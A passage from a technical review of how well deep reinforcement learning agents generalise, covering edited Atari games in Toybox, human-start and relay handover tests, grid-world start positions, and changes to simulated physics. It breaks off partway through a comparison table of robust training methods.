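Witty and colleagues studied only one game and one family of algorithms. Amidar's fixed timetable makes it unusually easy to learn as a memorised routine, and always starting from the same state gives an agent no incentive to learn how to play from any other. The study also did not use sticky actions, so the only disruptions during training came from the agent's own exploratory moves. An agent trained in a noisier game might have been less fragile, as the success of random openings also suggests.

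However, the problem also occurs with non-deterministic training and in agents other than DQN. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that several kinds of agent, all trained with sticky actions, scored lower on simplified versions of Atari games, while most people scored as well or better.

In November 2021, Witty and colleagues published a journal version of their paper in *Applied AI Letters*, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. The abstract reports the same findings but adds that they focus on the DQNs "that kicked off the modern era of deep RL". In 2018 they had called their agent state of the art. The new description is narrower and more accurate, since the experiments were always about DQN rather than deep reinforcement learning as a whole.

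### Toybox

The same research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst extended the idea of an editable game to a small collection of games. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) compare their approach to the acceptance tests that software engineers run before releasing a program. A tester writes down what a competent agent should be able to do, sets up a situation that requires it, and rejects the agent if it fails.

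Toybox contains versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A tester can pause a game at any moment, export its full state as a text file, edit the file and resume play from the new state. On an ordinary laptop, Tosch and colleagues ran Toybox's Breakout at about 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for the Arcade Learning Environment. With the standard interface that connects games to learning algorithms, the speeds were 7,200 and 3,400 frames per second.

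Toybox's versions of the Atari games are not exact copies, because the original source code is not available. To check that they were close enough, researchers trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and compared the results with those from the original games. In Breakout and Amidar, the agents' scores were similar to those from the originals, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable, because Toybox has only the first level.

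Foley and colleagues trained two Breakout agents, for 10 million and 50 million steps, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. They then launched the ball at every 5 degrees around the circle and gave each agent 30 attempts at each angle. Both agents coped well with most launches, although their scores varied a great deal. They scored nothing when the ball travelled horizontally, but no player could have scored, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. The 50-million-step agent also had some trouble with vertical launches, because it sometimes hit the ball straight up and down repeatedly with the centre of the paddle without making progress.

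This is a much better result than DQN's in Amidar, but the test was probably easier. The ball in Breakout travels at many angles during an ordinary game, so after a bounce or two the agent is likely to be in a familiar situation.

The agents did worse when they had to aim the ball. Players of Breakout can score quickly by tunnelling, which means clearing a column of bricks and sending the ball through the gap so that it bounces around above the wall. Mnih and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that a successful DQN agent learned this strategy. For every brick on the board, Foley and colleagues cleared the rest of its column and measured how long the agent took to hit it. The agents sent the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged, whereas an agent that understood tunnels should have finished any of them quickly. The 10-million-step agent favoured the right side of the screen,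 and the 50-million-step agent favoured the centre column.

Foley and colleagues rejected the idea that their agents exploited tunnels. Their result shows that a tunnel in a recording of play is poor evidence of a strategy, since an agent that habitually hits the ball to one column will dig a tunnel there even if it has no strategy of tunnelling. It does not show that Mnih and colleagues were wrong about DQN, because Foley and colleagues tested a different algorithm.

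Tosch and colleagues used Toybox to test whether an agent playing Amidar had learned to avoid enemies or had only memorised their routes. Their agent had trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, while enemies followed their usual routes. They tested it with those routes and with three new rules for enemy movement: one that they believed the original designers had intended, one in which enemies turned at random at each junction, and one in which enemies chased the player on sight.

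The agent made good progress at the beginning of the game under every rule, but this was not a demanding test because the enemies start far from the player. Tosch and colleagues therefore moved them close. To their surprise, the agent still did well by using the jump button, which lets the player pass an enemy safely a limited number of times. When they disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under all three new rules.

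The agent survived longer with the usual timetable because moving the enemies had no lasting effect in that condition, not because it was skilled at escaping. An enemy that follows a timetable jumps to the next position in the table on the next step, wherever the tester has put it. The enemy shift in Witty and colleagues' study would have been undone in the same way unless it also changed the enemy's place in the timetable. Their description of it as a shift along the enemy's path suggests that it did.

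Tosch and colleagues concluded that the agents may have memorised the paths they had seen rather than learned to avoid enemies. This is plausible, but the test does not prove it. A player surrounded by five enemies and unable to jump might have no escape, and the researchers did not report how a person or a specially trained agent would have done from the same position.

In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them to see whether the agent would move to the remaining one. The agent kept to its usual positions, and did the same when there were no shields. They gave this result little weight because even random actions score fairly well in their version of the game.

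In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later used Toybox to check explanations of what agents had learned. Researchers often support such explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. They collected 46 claims about agents from papers using these maps, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

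In Amidar, saliency maps for an A2C agent highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player. The displayed number has no effect on the game, but it rises as the game goes on, so Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using it to tell which move came next. They edited the number while leaving the tracks, the player and the enemies alone. When the number jumped to random values or kept returning to zero, the agent earned less reward, usually because it died early. The saliency maps looked much the same, so they did not reflect the change in the agent's play.

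When a test starts partway through a person's game, the screen may show a score that the agent has never seen at that point, as well as an unfamiliar position and pattern of filled segments. The agent could fail because of the score alone, and a tester would need an editable version of the game to find out.

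## What happens when an agent takes over from another agent or a person?

In 2015, three years before Witty and colleagues modified a single Atari game, Amidar, researchers tested agents on 49 Atari games by starting them from positions a person had reached during play. Later tests used positions reached by another trained agent. Most of the agents in these tests do much worse after taking over than from their usual start.

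### Human starts on Atari

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced human starts. For each game, they randomly selected 100 starting points from a professional player's play. The agent took over from each point and played until the game ended or the total playing time, including the person's, reached 30 minutes. Its score included only the points it won itself.

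Raw scores vary enormously between games, so they put them on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random player) / (professional − random player)

An agent that does no better than random button-pressing gets 0, and one that matches the professional gets 100. The random player started from the same states as the agent.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used the same test on Double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less. Ordinary DQN computes its training target from the highest of its value estimates for the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If five actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.67 on average. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network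 but takes that action's value from the older copy of the network, which is less likely to have made the same error.

The table shows the median normalised scores over 49 games. Gorila is a version of DQN that Nair and colleagues built to play and learn on many machines in parallel.

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5 | 47.5 |
| Gorila | 96 | 78 |
| Double DQN | 114.7 | 88.4 |
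| Double DQN, tuned | not reported | 116.7 |

DQN's median fell by about half, but other conditions changed along with the starting position. Episodes ended after 5 minutes with no-op starts and after 30 minutes with human starts. The reference scores for the professional and the random player also differed between the two conditions. In addition, van Hasselt and colleagues took DQN's no-op scores from Mnih and colleagues but its human-start scores from Nair and colleagues.

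The reference scores alone can greatly change a result. In Assault, a shooting game, DQN's raw score was almost the same in both conditions, at 3,359 and 3,332, but its normalised score rose from 246 to 685 because the professional's reference score fell from 1,496 to 629. In Video Pinball, the professional's reference score for human starts was lower than the random player's, so the normalised score means very little.

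The raw scores still suggest that DQN had a weakness. It won fewer points from human starts in at least 42 of the 49 games, although it was allowed to play for longer. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a Freeway game lasts a fixed time and a player who joins late has less time to score. DQN's Freeway score fell from 30.3 to 25.8, and the professional's reference score fell almost as much, from 29.6 to 25.6.

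In Asterix, DQN averaged 6,012 points with no-op starts but only 125 with human starts. A shortage of points to win cannot explain this drop, because the random player scored 165 from the same 100 positions. DQN scored below the random player in seven games with human starts and in none with no-op starts. In Amidar, DQN's score fell from 740 to 133, while the professional's reference score fell only from 1,676 to 1,540. This fits what Witty and colleagues later found in their imitation of Amidar.

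Gorila outscored DQN in 31 games with no-op starts and in 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues took this as a sign that Gorila was especially good at generalising, and suggested that this was because its 100 parallel players encountered many more states. That explanation is plausible, but they always used 100 players, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing more states from the other differences between Gorila and DQN.

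Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN was more robust than DQN and did not exploit the games' determinism. Its median score fell by about 23%, compared with 49% for DQN. The tuned version scored highest from human starts, but without a no-op score for it, we can't tell whether tuning helped specifically with unfamiliar positions or made the agent better overall. Double DQN is now a baseline for newer agents. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) outscored it in 47 of 57 Atari games by training two value functions instead of one.

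### The relay procedure

Human starts require a person to play every game first, and the person may leave the agent in a hopeless position. Lan and colleagues largely avoid both problems in relay-evaluation by taking states from other trained agents' best episodes. These episodes can still contain many states unfamiliar to the agent being tested, because policies that behave quite differently can earn the same return, as Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) point out in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*.

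Lan and colleagues ran the test on four simulated robots that learn to move forward: the human-like Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the robot falls, which the simulator detects mainly from the height and angle of the body. The researchers left out HalfCheetah, another common robot, because its simulator keeps running after a fall.

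The procedure has five steps:

1. Train ten agents independently with each of four algorithms on each robot, which makes 160 agents.
2. Record 200 episodes from each agent and keep the 100 with the highest returns.
3. Sample five states from each of these episodes, all at least 500 steps before the end.
4. Put the robot in one of these states and give control to a different agent, the test agent.
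5. Count a failure if the robot falls within the next 500 steps.

Every agent is tested from states supplied by the other agents, which Lan and colleagues call "strangers". Each stranger supplies 500 states. When the test agents and the strangers come from different algorithms, each combination of algorithms has 100 pairs of agents and 50,000 test starts.

A controllable state s_t is formally defined as one from a high-return episode of T steps, with t ≤ T − L, where L is the length of the test, here 500 steps. The definition sets no threshold for a high return, but in practice an episode qualifies if it is in the better half of the agent's own episodes. The quality of the states therefore depends on the agents that supply them. All of the agents here had at least a decent average return from their usual starts.

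In a full episode of 1,000 steps, the handover can happen at any point in the first 500. If it happens after a few steps, the test agent begins close to its usual starting state, so these cases are probably among the easiest.

### How often the robots fall

The three standard algorithms were PPO, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for its return. The fourth was a form of PPO that trains agents to withstand small errors in their observations. Lan and colleagues used the SA-PPO version for Humanoid and ATLA-PPO for the other robots.

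The table shows how often test agents failed after taking over from agents that were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in random seed. Reference rates are in brackets.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.92%) | 60.5% (0.62%) | 81.6% (3.9%) | 77.0% (0.12%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9% (0.78%) | 36.9% (0.31%) | 70.1% (0.00%) | 76.2% (0.64%) |
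| Hopper | 32.6% (0.37%) | 19.8% (0.53%) | 56.5% (0.85%) | 39.5% (0.01%) |
| Ant | 2.7% (0.63%) | 10.0% (1.11%) | 3.5% (1.03%) | 3.8% (1.26%) |

The reference rate is how often the strangers fell when they themselves continued from the same states. Lan and colleagues also describe it as the failure rate in regular testing, but the two are different. For example, SAC agents on Hopper fell in 5.75% of ordinary episodes, while their reference rate was 0.37%. The low reference rates show that at least one policy could reliably keep the robot upright from these states.

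Humanoid was the hardest robot to take over. PPO agents fell over when started from 3.9% of their own states and 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. SAC agents did best overall, but still fell over when started from 38.0% of other SAC agents' states.

Ant was much easier, with failure rates of 10% or less for every combination of algorithms. Lan and colleagues attribute this to its four legs, which make it hard to knock over. Even so, Ant agents fell several times as often as the reference agents. An Ant that stayed upright but stopped walking would not count as a fall, so these low rates do not show that the agents carried on well.

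Most falls happened soon after the handover. When SAC agents took over a Humanoid from other SAC agents, 21% fell within 50 steps, 31% within 100, and 38% within the full 500.

Lan and colleagues also checked whether the simulator registered falls too early. They let the Humanoid continue after a registered fall and counted a failure only if its return over the 500 steps was below 1,500. A normal return was about 2,800. SAC agents still failed in 32.5% of cases, so most of the robots that the simulator had stopped would not have recovered.

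### Differences between agents

The failure rate depends on the agent that supplied the start states as well as on the agent being tested. On Humanoid, SAC agents failed from 33.6% of the states supplied by TD3 agents and 83.8% of those supplied by SA-PPO agents. TD3 agents failed from 96.2% of the SA-PPO states, the highest rate in the study. The SA-PPO agents also had the highest average return on Humanoid, about 6,600 per episode compared with 5,600 for SAC.

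Another experiment suggests that speed may be part of the reason. Lan and colleagues trained 40 more SAC agents on Humanoid with randomly chosen settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, and used the best ten as strangers. The original SAC agents failed from 16.6% of the new strangers' states, down from 38.0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of the random settings produced slower runners, which were easier to take over from. However, the PPO agents' failure rate hardly changed, falling from 83.9% to 79.5%.

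A relay result therefore depends on both the test agent and the strangers it takes over from. A developer could make the same test agent look much better or worse by choosing different strangers, so two failure rates are comparable only if both test agents started from the same set of states.

Agents trained with the same algorithm also differed widely. Lan and colleagues report the SAC result on Humanoid as 38.0 ± 33.9% but do not define the second number. If 38% of tests ended in a fall, the standard deviation of the individual outcomes would be about 48.5 points. The reported 33.9 is too small for that and is more likely the standard deviation between agents or between pairs of agents.

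Some SAC agents or pairs may have almost never failed while others failed most of the time. One likely reason is that agents learn different running postures, so some pairs match better than others. PPO agents did badly more consistently, with a failure rate of 81.6 ± 19.1%. Since the agents within each group differed only in their random seed, testing one agent per algorithm could easily rank the algorithms wrongly.

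The figures for shorter tests have a much smaller spread, about 11 points for the same pairing of SAC agents at 200 steps. Shortening the test would hardly reduce the spread that much, so Lan and colleagues may have combined those results differently. The percentages for 50 and 100 steps are therefore only roughly comparable with the 38%.

### Why resistance to bad observations did not carry over

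SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO train an agent to keep performing well when an adversary slightly alters its sensor readings. Lan and colleagues tested whether this robustness also helps after a handover. It helped somewhat on two robots. On Humanoid, these agents failed in 63% to 77% of handover states, depending on the stranger, compared with 78% to 93% for ordinary PPO. On Hopper, they failed in 37% to 44%, compared with 56% to 70% for ordinary PPO. But on Walker2d, they did slightly worse than ordinary PPO with every kind of stranger.

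Lan and colleagues explain that this training only prepares an agent for slightly perturbed states, whereas a stranger's states can be very different from the agent's own. The two situations also require different responses. When an adversary alters a reading, the robot's body is still where the agent's own policy put it, so the right action is usually the one it would have taken without the alteration. After a handover, the readings are accurate but the body is in an unfamiliar position, so the agent needs a different action, which it doesn't learn by being trained to disregard small errors.

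### Relay-evaluation and agent swaps

Relay-evaluation closely resembles the agent swaps that Witty and colleagues had described five years earlier. Lan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed controllable states and relay-evaluation before. They cite neither Witty and colleagues nor Nair and colleagues. Witty and colleagues had also written, in 2018, that to their knowledge nobody had used artificial agents in this way to evaluate generalisation.

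The basic idea therefore comes from the earlier paper. Lan and colleagues added the restriction to controllable states and ran a much larger experiment, with 160 agents on four robots instead of a few related agents in one game.

The restriction makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent died soon after taking over in Amidar, the first agent might already have led the player into a trap. Lan and colleagues largely rule this out, because the first agent did well when it kept playing from the same state.

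The Amidar test had the advantage of measuring both reward and the error in the agent's value estimates, so it could detect an agent that survived without achieving anything. It also let Witty and colleagues compare swaps with other changes to the same game.

Once a robot regains its usual posture and speed after the handover, it is back in familiar states, which may be why most of the falls come early. In Amidar, however, filled segments stay filled, so the board may look unfamiliar for the rest of the level.

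### Starting in rooms that an earlier policy visited

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents by starting them in places that an earlier version of the same network had visited. They used MiniGrid and BabyAI, two collections of small grid worlds in which an agent moves between rooms. In BabyAI, the agent also follows written instructions, such as "go to the red ball". They first trained each network to imitate expert demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and task.

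They found new starting positions by running the imitation-trained policy 100 times on each combination, with more randomness than usual in its choices, and noting which rooms it entered. They then placed the fully trained agent at ten random positions in each of these rooms and measured how often it completed the task in one attempt. The layout and the task were the same as in training, and the task was still possible to complete from the new positions.

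The table gives success rates from the usual start, then from the visited rooms. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. Polychromic PPO, the new method, rewards sets of attempts that are both varied and successful.

| Environment | Imitation only | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% → 30.2% | 73.0% → 41.3% | 46.2% → 21.1% | 80.2% → 60.6% |
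| Pickup | 21.4% → 15.2% | 39.8% → 22.0% | 33.4% → 12.5% | 63.2% → 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% → 20.0% | 45.4% → 19.3% | 32.2% → 16.6% | 47.0% → 30.6% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% → 23.8% | 33.4% → 22.5% | 38.8% → 26.6% | 45.2% → 34.3% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% → 65.0% | 89.6% → 82.7% | 89.2% → 15.3% | 92.4% → 88.7% |

In Four Rooms, REINFORCE and PPO had almost equal success rates from the usual start, at 89.6% and 89.2%, so there was no reason to prefer REINFORCE based on those scores. From the other rooms, REINFORCE still succeeded in 82.7% of attempts, but PPO succeeded in only 15.3%.

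In four of the five environments, PPO also did worse from the visited rooms than the policy it began with, even though further training had improved its success rate from the usual start in all five.

The tasks themselves do not seem to have been much harder from the new positions. The success rate of the imitation-trained policy changed by no more than about 6 percentage points in any environment, and in Bosslevel it rose. This policy had an advantage, because Hamid and colleagues chose the rooms from those it had visited. But its 65.0% success rate in Four Rooms shows that a network of the same design could often reach the goal from positions where PPO nearly always failed.

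This test is looser than relay-evaluation because the agent starts at a random position in a room the earlier policy entered, rather than in an exact state that policy reached, and because the earlier policy need not have completed the task. Hamid and colleagues give no margin of error for the results from the new rooms.

They argue that further training by reinforcement learning often makes a policy concentrate on a few rewarding behaviours and lose the variety it had learned from demonstrations. This would explain why PPO did worse than the policy it started from, but not why REINFORCE, which also has no built-in reward for variety, kept nearly all of its success in Four Rooms.

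## What happens when the dynamics change?

A change in dynamics affects every step of an episode, whereas an agent that starts in an unfamiliar state may soon return to familiar ones, where its policy works as usual. A small change in dynamics can therefore do more harm than a small change in start state, and two short calculations show how much more.

### Two worst-case bounds

If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, a fixed policy's discounted return from any state lies between 0 and Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax/(1 − γ).

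Suppose a tester changes the start-state distribution from μ to μ̃. The total variation distance d between the two is half the sum of |μ(s) − μ̃(s)| over all states. It is the share of probability that must move between states to turn μ into μ̃. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from states with the highest possible return to states with a return of 0. The expected return therefore changes by at most

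d · Rmax/(1 − γ).

Now suppose the start stays the same and the dynamics change from T to T̃. Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the old and new distributions of the next state. Write v(s) and ṽ(s) for the policy's value under the old and new dynamics, and D for the largest gap between them in any state. The reward for the current step is the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from later steps. If the policy picks action a in state s, then

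v(s) − ṽ(s) = γ Σ [T(s, a, s′) − T̃(s, a, s′)] v(s′) + γ Σ T̃(s, a, s′) [v(s′) − ṽ(s′)],

with both sums over the next state s′. The sum containing T − T̃ is the cost of landing somewhere else on this one step. By the reasoning used for a changed start, it contributes at most γ·e·Rmax/(1 − γ). The remaining sum is the cost of all the altered steps still to come, which is at most γD. So D ≤ γ·e·Rmax/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

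D ≤ γ · e · Rmax/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the highest possible return is 100. A start shift of d = 0.1 allows the return to fall by at most 10, while a dynamics shift of only e = 0.01 allows it to fall by up to 99.

A simple example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step, for a return of 100. If one episode in ten begins in a pit with no reward and no way out, the expected return falls to 90, so the start bound is exact. If instead the agent has a 1% chance of falling into the pit on every step, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The loss of about 50 is the largest possible with these numbers, but the formula gives 99 because it counts the full loss from a fall at every step, even when the agent is already in the pit.

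Both bounds only limit how large the loss can be, and an agent that notices the change and corrects for it may lose nothing. The dynamics bound is also of little use for simulated robots, where physics is usually deterministic. A slightly heavier pendulum reaches a slightly different angle on the next step. That counts as a different state, so e is 1 even if the angles differ by a fraction of a degree, and the formula then allows a loss of 9,900 out of 100. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for agents that combine policies from earlier tasks, assuming that the tasks have a particular linear structure. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much a trained robot loses when its weight changes.

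### Six tasks with adjustable physics

Packer and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2018. They made two or three physical parameters adjustable in each of six standard control tasks. The network received the state of the simulation, such as the position and speed of a cart, but not these parameters.

| Task | Success | Parameters: default value (random range) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart for at least 195 steps | Push force 10 (5–15), pole length 0.5 (0.25–0.75), pole mass 0.1 (0.05–0.5) |
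| MountainCar | Drive an underpowered car up a hill within 110 steps | Push force 0.001 (0.0005–0.005), car mass 0.0025 (0.001–0.005) |
| Acrobot | Swing the end of a two-link arm to a set height within 80 steps | Length, mass and moment of inertia of the links, each 1 (0.75–1.25) |
| Pendulum | Stay within 60° of upright for the last 100 of 200 steps | Length and mass, each 1 (0.75–1.25) |
| HalfCheetah | Walk 20 metres | Power 0.90 (0.70–1.10), torso density 1,000 (750–1,250), joint friction 0.8 (0.5–1.1) |
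| Hopper | Walk 20 metres | Power 0.75 (0.60–0.90), density and friction as for HalfCheetah |

Each task has three versions. In the default version, the parameters never change. In the random version, the simulator draws every parameter from its random range at the start of each episode. In the extreme version, it draws every parameter from intervals just below and above that range. For example, an extreme Hopper has a power of 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10, a torso density of 500–750 or 1,250–1,500, and a friction of 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4.

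Packer and colleagues scored agents by the percentage of episodes in which they succeeded instead of by their return. A robot with a heavier torso uses more energy, so it earns less reward for the same walk, but the criterion for success, walking 20 metres, is the same for every robot.

Training on each version and testing on each version gives nine pairs. Packer and colleagues reduced five of them to three summary scores:

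| | Tested on default | Tested on random | Tested on extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on default** | Default | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| **Trained on random** | not used | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| **Trained on extreme** | not used | not used | not used |

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three extrapolation success rates. If an agent's rates were 80%, 40% and 50%, the score would be the cube root of 80 × 40 × 50, which is about 54%. The ordinary average would be 57%. The difference grows when one rate is very low, and a rate of zero makes the score zero.

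Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and was tested on 1,000. For every version of every task, Packer and colleagues tried many settings, such as learning rates, and kept those that did best on the version the agent had trained on, so they didn't tune the agents on unfamiliar physics. They repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 49,410 experiments. This repetition protects the results from lucky seeds much better than Witty and colleagues' use of single agents in Amidar.

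### Plain algorithms

The table gives each method's average success rates over the six tasks, using the kind of network that suited it best. EPOpt and RL², explained below, are designed for changing environments.

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 10% | 21% | 5% |
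| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Agents trained on the default version usually did much worse on the random version and worse again on the extreme one. This was partly by design, because Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that a default agent would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. More informatively, A2C and PPO handled random parameters fairly well if they had trained on random parameters, without any special mechanism for doing so.

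Hopper was much harder than average. PPO succeeded in 86% of default episodes, but its interpolation score was 40% and its extrapolation score was 10%. For interpolation, the agent trained on the random version and was tested on new draws from the same ranges. It may have scored only 40% because that version was hard to learn, but this can't be distinguished from a failure to generalise without the agent's success rate on the training draws.

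A2C has a higher average extrapolation score than PPO, 64% to 48%, but the gap comes entirely from Pendulum. Over the other five tasks, both algorithms average 58%. On Pendulum, A2C scored 90% for extrapolation and PPO scored 0%. PPO's standard network never succeeded there after training on default parameters, which is a failure to learn the task rather than a failure to generalise. Some PPO runs did learn it when they trained on random parameters, which gave an interpolation score of 32%.

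In MountainCar, agents did better in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. A2C scored 80% on default, 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues found that many of the extreme settings combine a strong push with a light car, which makes the hill easy to climb. A parameter's distance from its usual value is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a test is.

Videos of HalfCheetah gave some idea of how varied training helps. Agents trained on the default version kept their bodies level, but those trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. These leaning agents were slower but could recover after falling on their faces.

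### EPOpt and RL²

EPOpt, short for ensemble policy optimisation, trains the agent mainly on the conditions it handles worst. In each round, the agent plays 100 episodes, each with newly drawn parameters, and the algorithm updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. Packer and colleagues used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst 10% after that. EPOpt needs an underlying learning algorithm, so they combined it with A2C and with PPO.

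RL² aims for a policy that adapts. Its network has a memory and receives the previous action and reward along with the current state. Each trial consists of several episodes, two in the main experiments. The memory carries over between episodes, while the weights stay fixed throughout the trial. In principle, the agent can adapt during the test without changing its weights, by using the first episode to discover how heavy or slippery things are and then acting on that in the second. Packer and colleagues scored only the last episode of each trial, to give the agent a chance to adapt.

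Neither method did well overall. RL² often failed to learn even the default version of a task. Its one clear success was Pendulum with A2C, where it scored almost 100% for interpolation and 82% for extrapolation, but plain A2C did at least as well. The interpolation score of RL² with A2C fell from 65% with one episode per trial to 46% with two and 41% with five, and Acrobot was the only task where it rose. Longer trials should have helped if the agent was learning about its environment from experience.

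EPOpt with A2C almost never succeeded. EPOpt with PPO was the exception among the specialised methods and had the highest interpolation score of all. It beat plain PPO in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, raising the interpolation score in Hopper from 40% to 81%. In the other three tasks it did about the same or worse. Packer and colleagues point out that the three tasks where it succeeded are those with continuous actions, where the agent chooses how hard to push rather than picking from a short list. They conclude that EPOpt needs continuous actions to work.

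This explanation fits PPO's results but may not account for A2C's. Plain A2C updates its network every 5 to 15 steps. With EPOpt, it updated only once every 100 complete episodes, or about 150 times in 15,000 episodes. PPO can learn more from a large batch because it goes over the same data several times.

The advantage of EPOpt with PPO also depends on Pendulum, where plain PPO failed to learn the default version. Without Pendulum, EPOpt with PPO averages 60% for extrapolation and plain PPO averages 58%. The advantage for interpolation holds up better, at 87% to 78%, but most of it comes from Hopper, where results varied greatly between runs.

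Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalise better than specialised ones. Their evidence supports this well as practical advice for someone training for 15,000 episodes, but less well as a claim about generalisation, because RL² and EPOpt with A2C mostly failed even when the physics stayed the same. With more training or a better network, they might have learned the default task and then handled changes better than A2C did.

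### Noise and lasting shifts

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* held the physics constant within each episode. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared shifts that last a whole episode with noise that changes at every step. Their five simulated tasks were Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, balancing a pole on a cart, and balancing two poles end to end. At test time they either added noise to the agent's observations, its actions or the physics, or drew new values for properties such as mass, friction, gravity and wind and kept them for the whole episode.

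They trained 12 policies for each setting and ran each for 20 test episodes. With PPO on Walker2d, the average return fell from 3,725 under normal physics to 3,229 with a moderate lasting shift and 2,462 with a shift twice as large, a loss of about a third. Noise in the actions did more damage at the same nominal sizes, reducing the return to 920. But the sizes are not truly comparable, because a given amount of noise in a joint's movement has no natural equivalent in kilograms.

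The plain algorithms were PPO, its older relative trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and TD3's predecessor deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). None was consistently the most robust. TRPO held up best against lasting shifts on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and PPO did on the two pole-balancing tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then modified PPO in several ways. The table shows its performance under lasting shifts, measured by the area under the curve of return against shift size. A high number means the policy kept a high return as the shift grew. The small network has 16 units per layer instead of 64. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Adversarial training distorts the agent's observations in the way most likely to disrupt its behaviour.

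| Task | PPO | Small network | Entropy bonus | Varied physics in training | Adversarial observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,316 | 3,272 | 2,233 | 1,086 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,970 | 1,780 | 1,940 | 1,186 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 3,035 | 2,678 | 3,748 | 2,035 |
| One pole | 942 | 999 | 1,000 | 999 | 406 |
| Two poles | 7,014 | 8,032 | 7,437 | 8,174 | 6,667 |

The three simplest changes raised the average in every task, though many of the differences were small compared with the spread between policies. Adversarial training, the most specialised of the four methods, lowered the average in four of the five tasks. It also had mixed results in Lan and colleagues' handover tests.

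Zhao and colleagues also compared seven versions of PPO and found that those with higher training returns tended to be less robust. For lasting shifts in the physics, the correlation ranged from −0.42 to −0.63 in four tasks and was +0.32 in the fifth. They warned that the standard practice of comparing training returns will often select the least robust algorithm.

The warning is too strong for lasting shifts. With only seven points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these is. The evidence is better for noise, with a correlation of −0.95 for noisy observations in HalfCheetah. The results for changed physics do show that a high training return does not guarantee robustness.

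### The average case and the worst case

Packer and colleagues ranked plain and specialised methods in 2018, and researchers have since developed stronger methods for changing dynamics. In *RRLS* (2024), Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues compared several of these newer methods on five simulated robots with altered masses and friction. All the methods used TD3 as the underlying algorithm, which removes one source of confusion in the earlier results.

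Zouitine and colleagues varied the mass of Ant's torso, normally 0.33, from 0.1 to 3.0, and also varied the masses of its two front legs. They tested each policy on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values and recorded its average score over the grid and its score at the worst point.

Plain TD3 trains only on the standard robot. Domain randomisation also uses TD3, but draws new parameters from the full range for each training episode. The other three methods train the agent against an adversary, a second policy that learns to make the agent fail. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary pushes the robot. In the noisy-action method (NR-MDP), it interferes with the robot's actions. In max-min TD3 (M2TD3), it chooses the masses and friction.

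The table gives averages over five robots and ten seeds. Each column is scaled separately, with plain TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1, so numbers in different columns are not comparable.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

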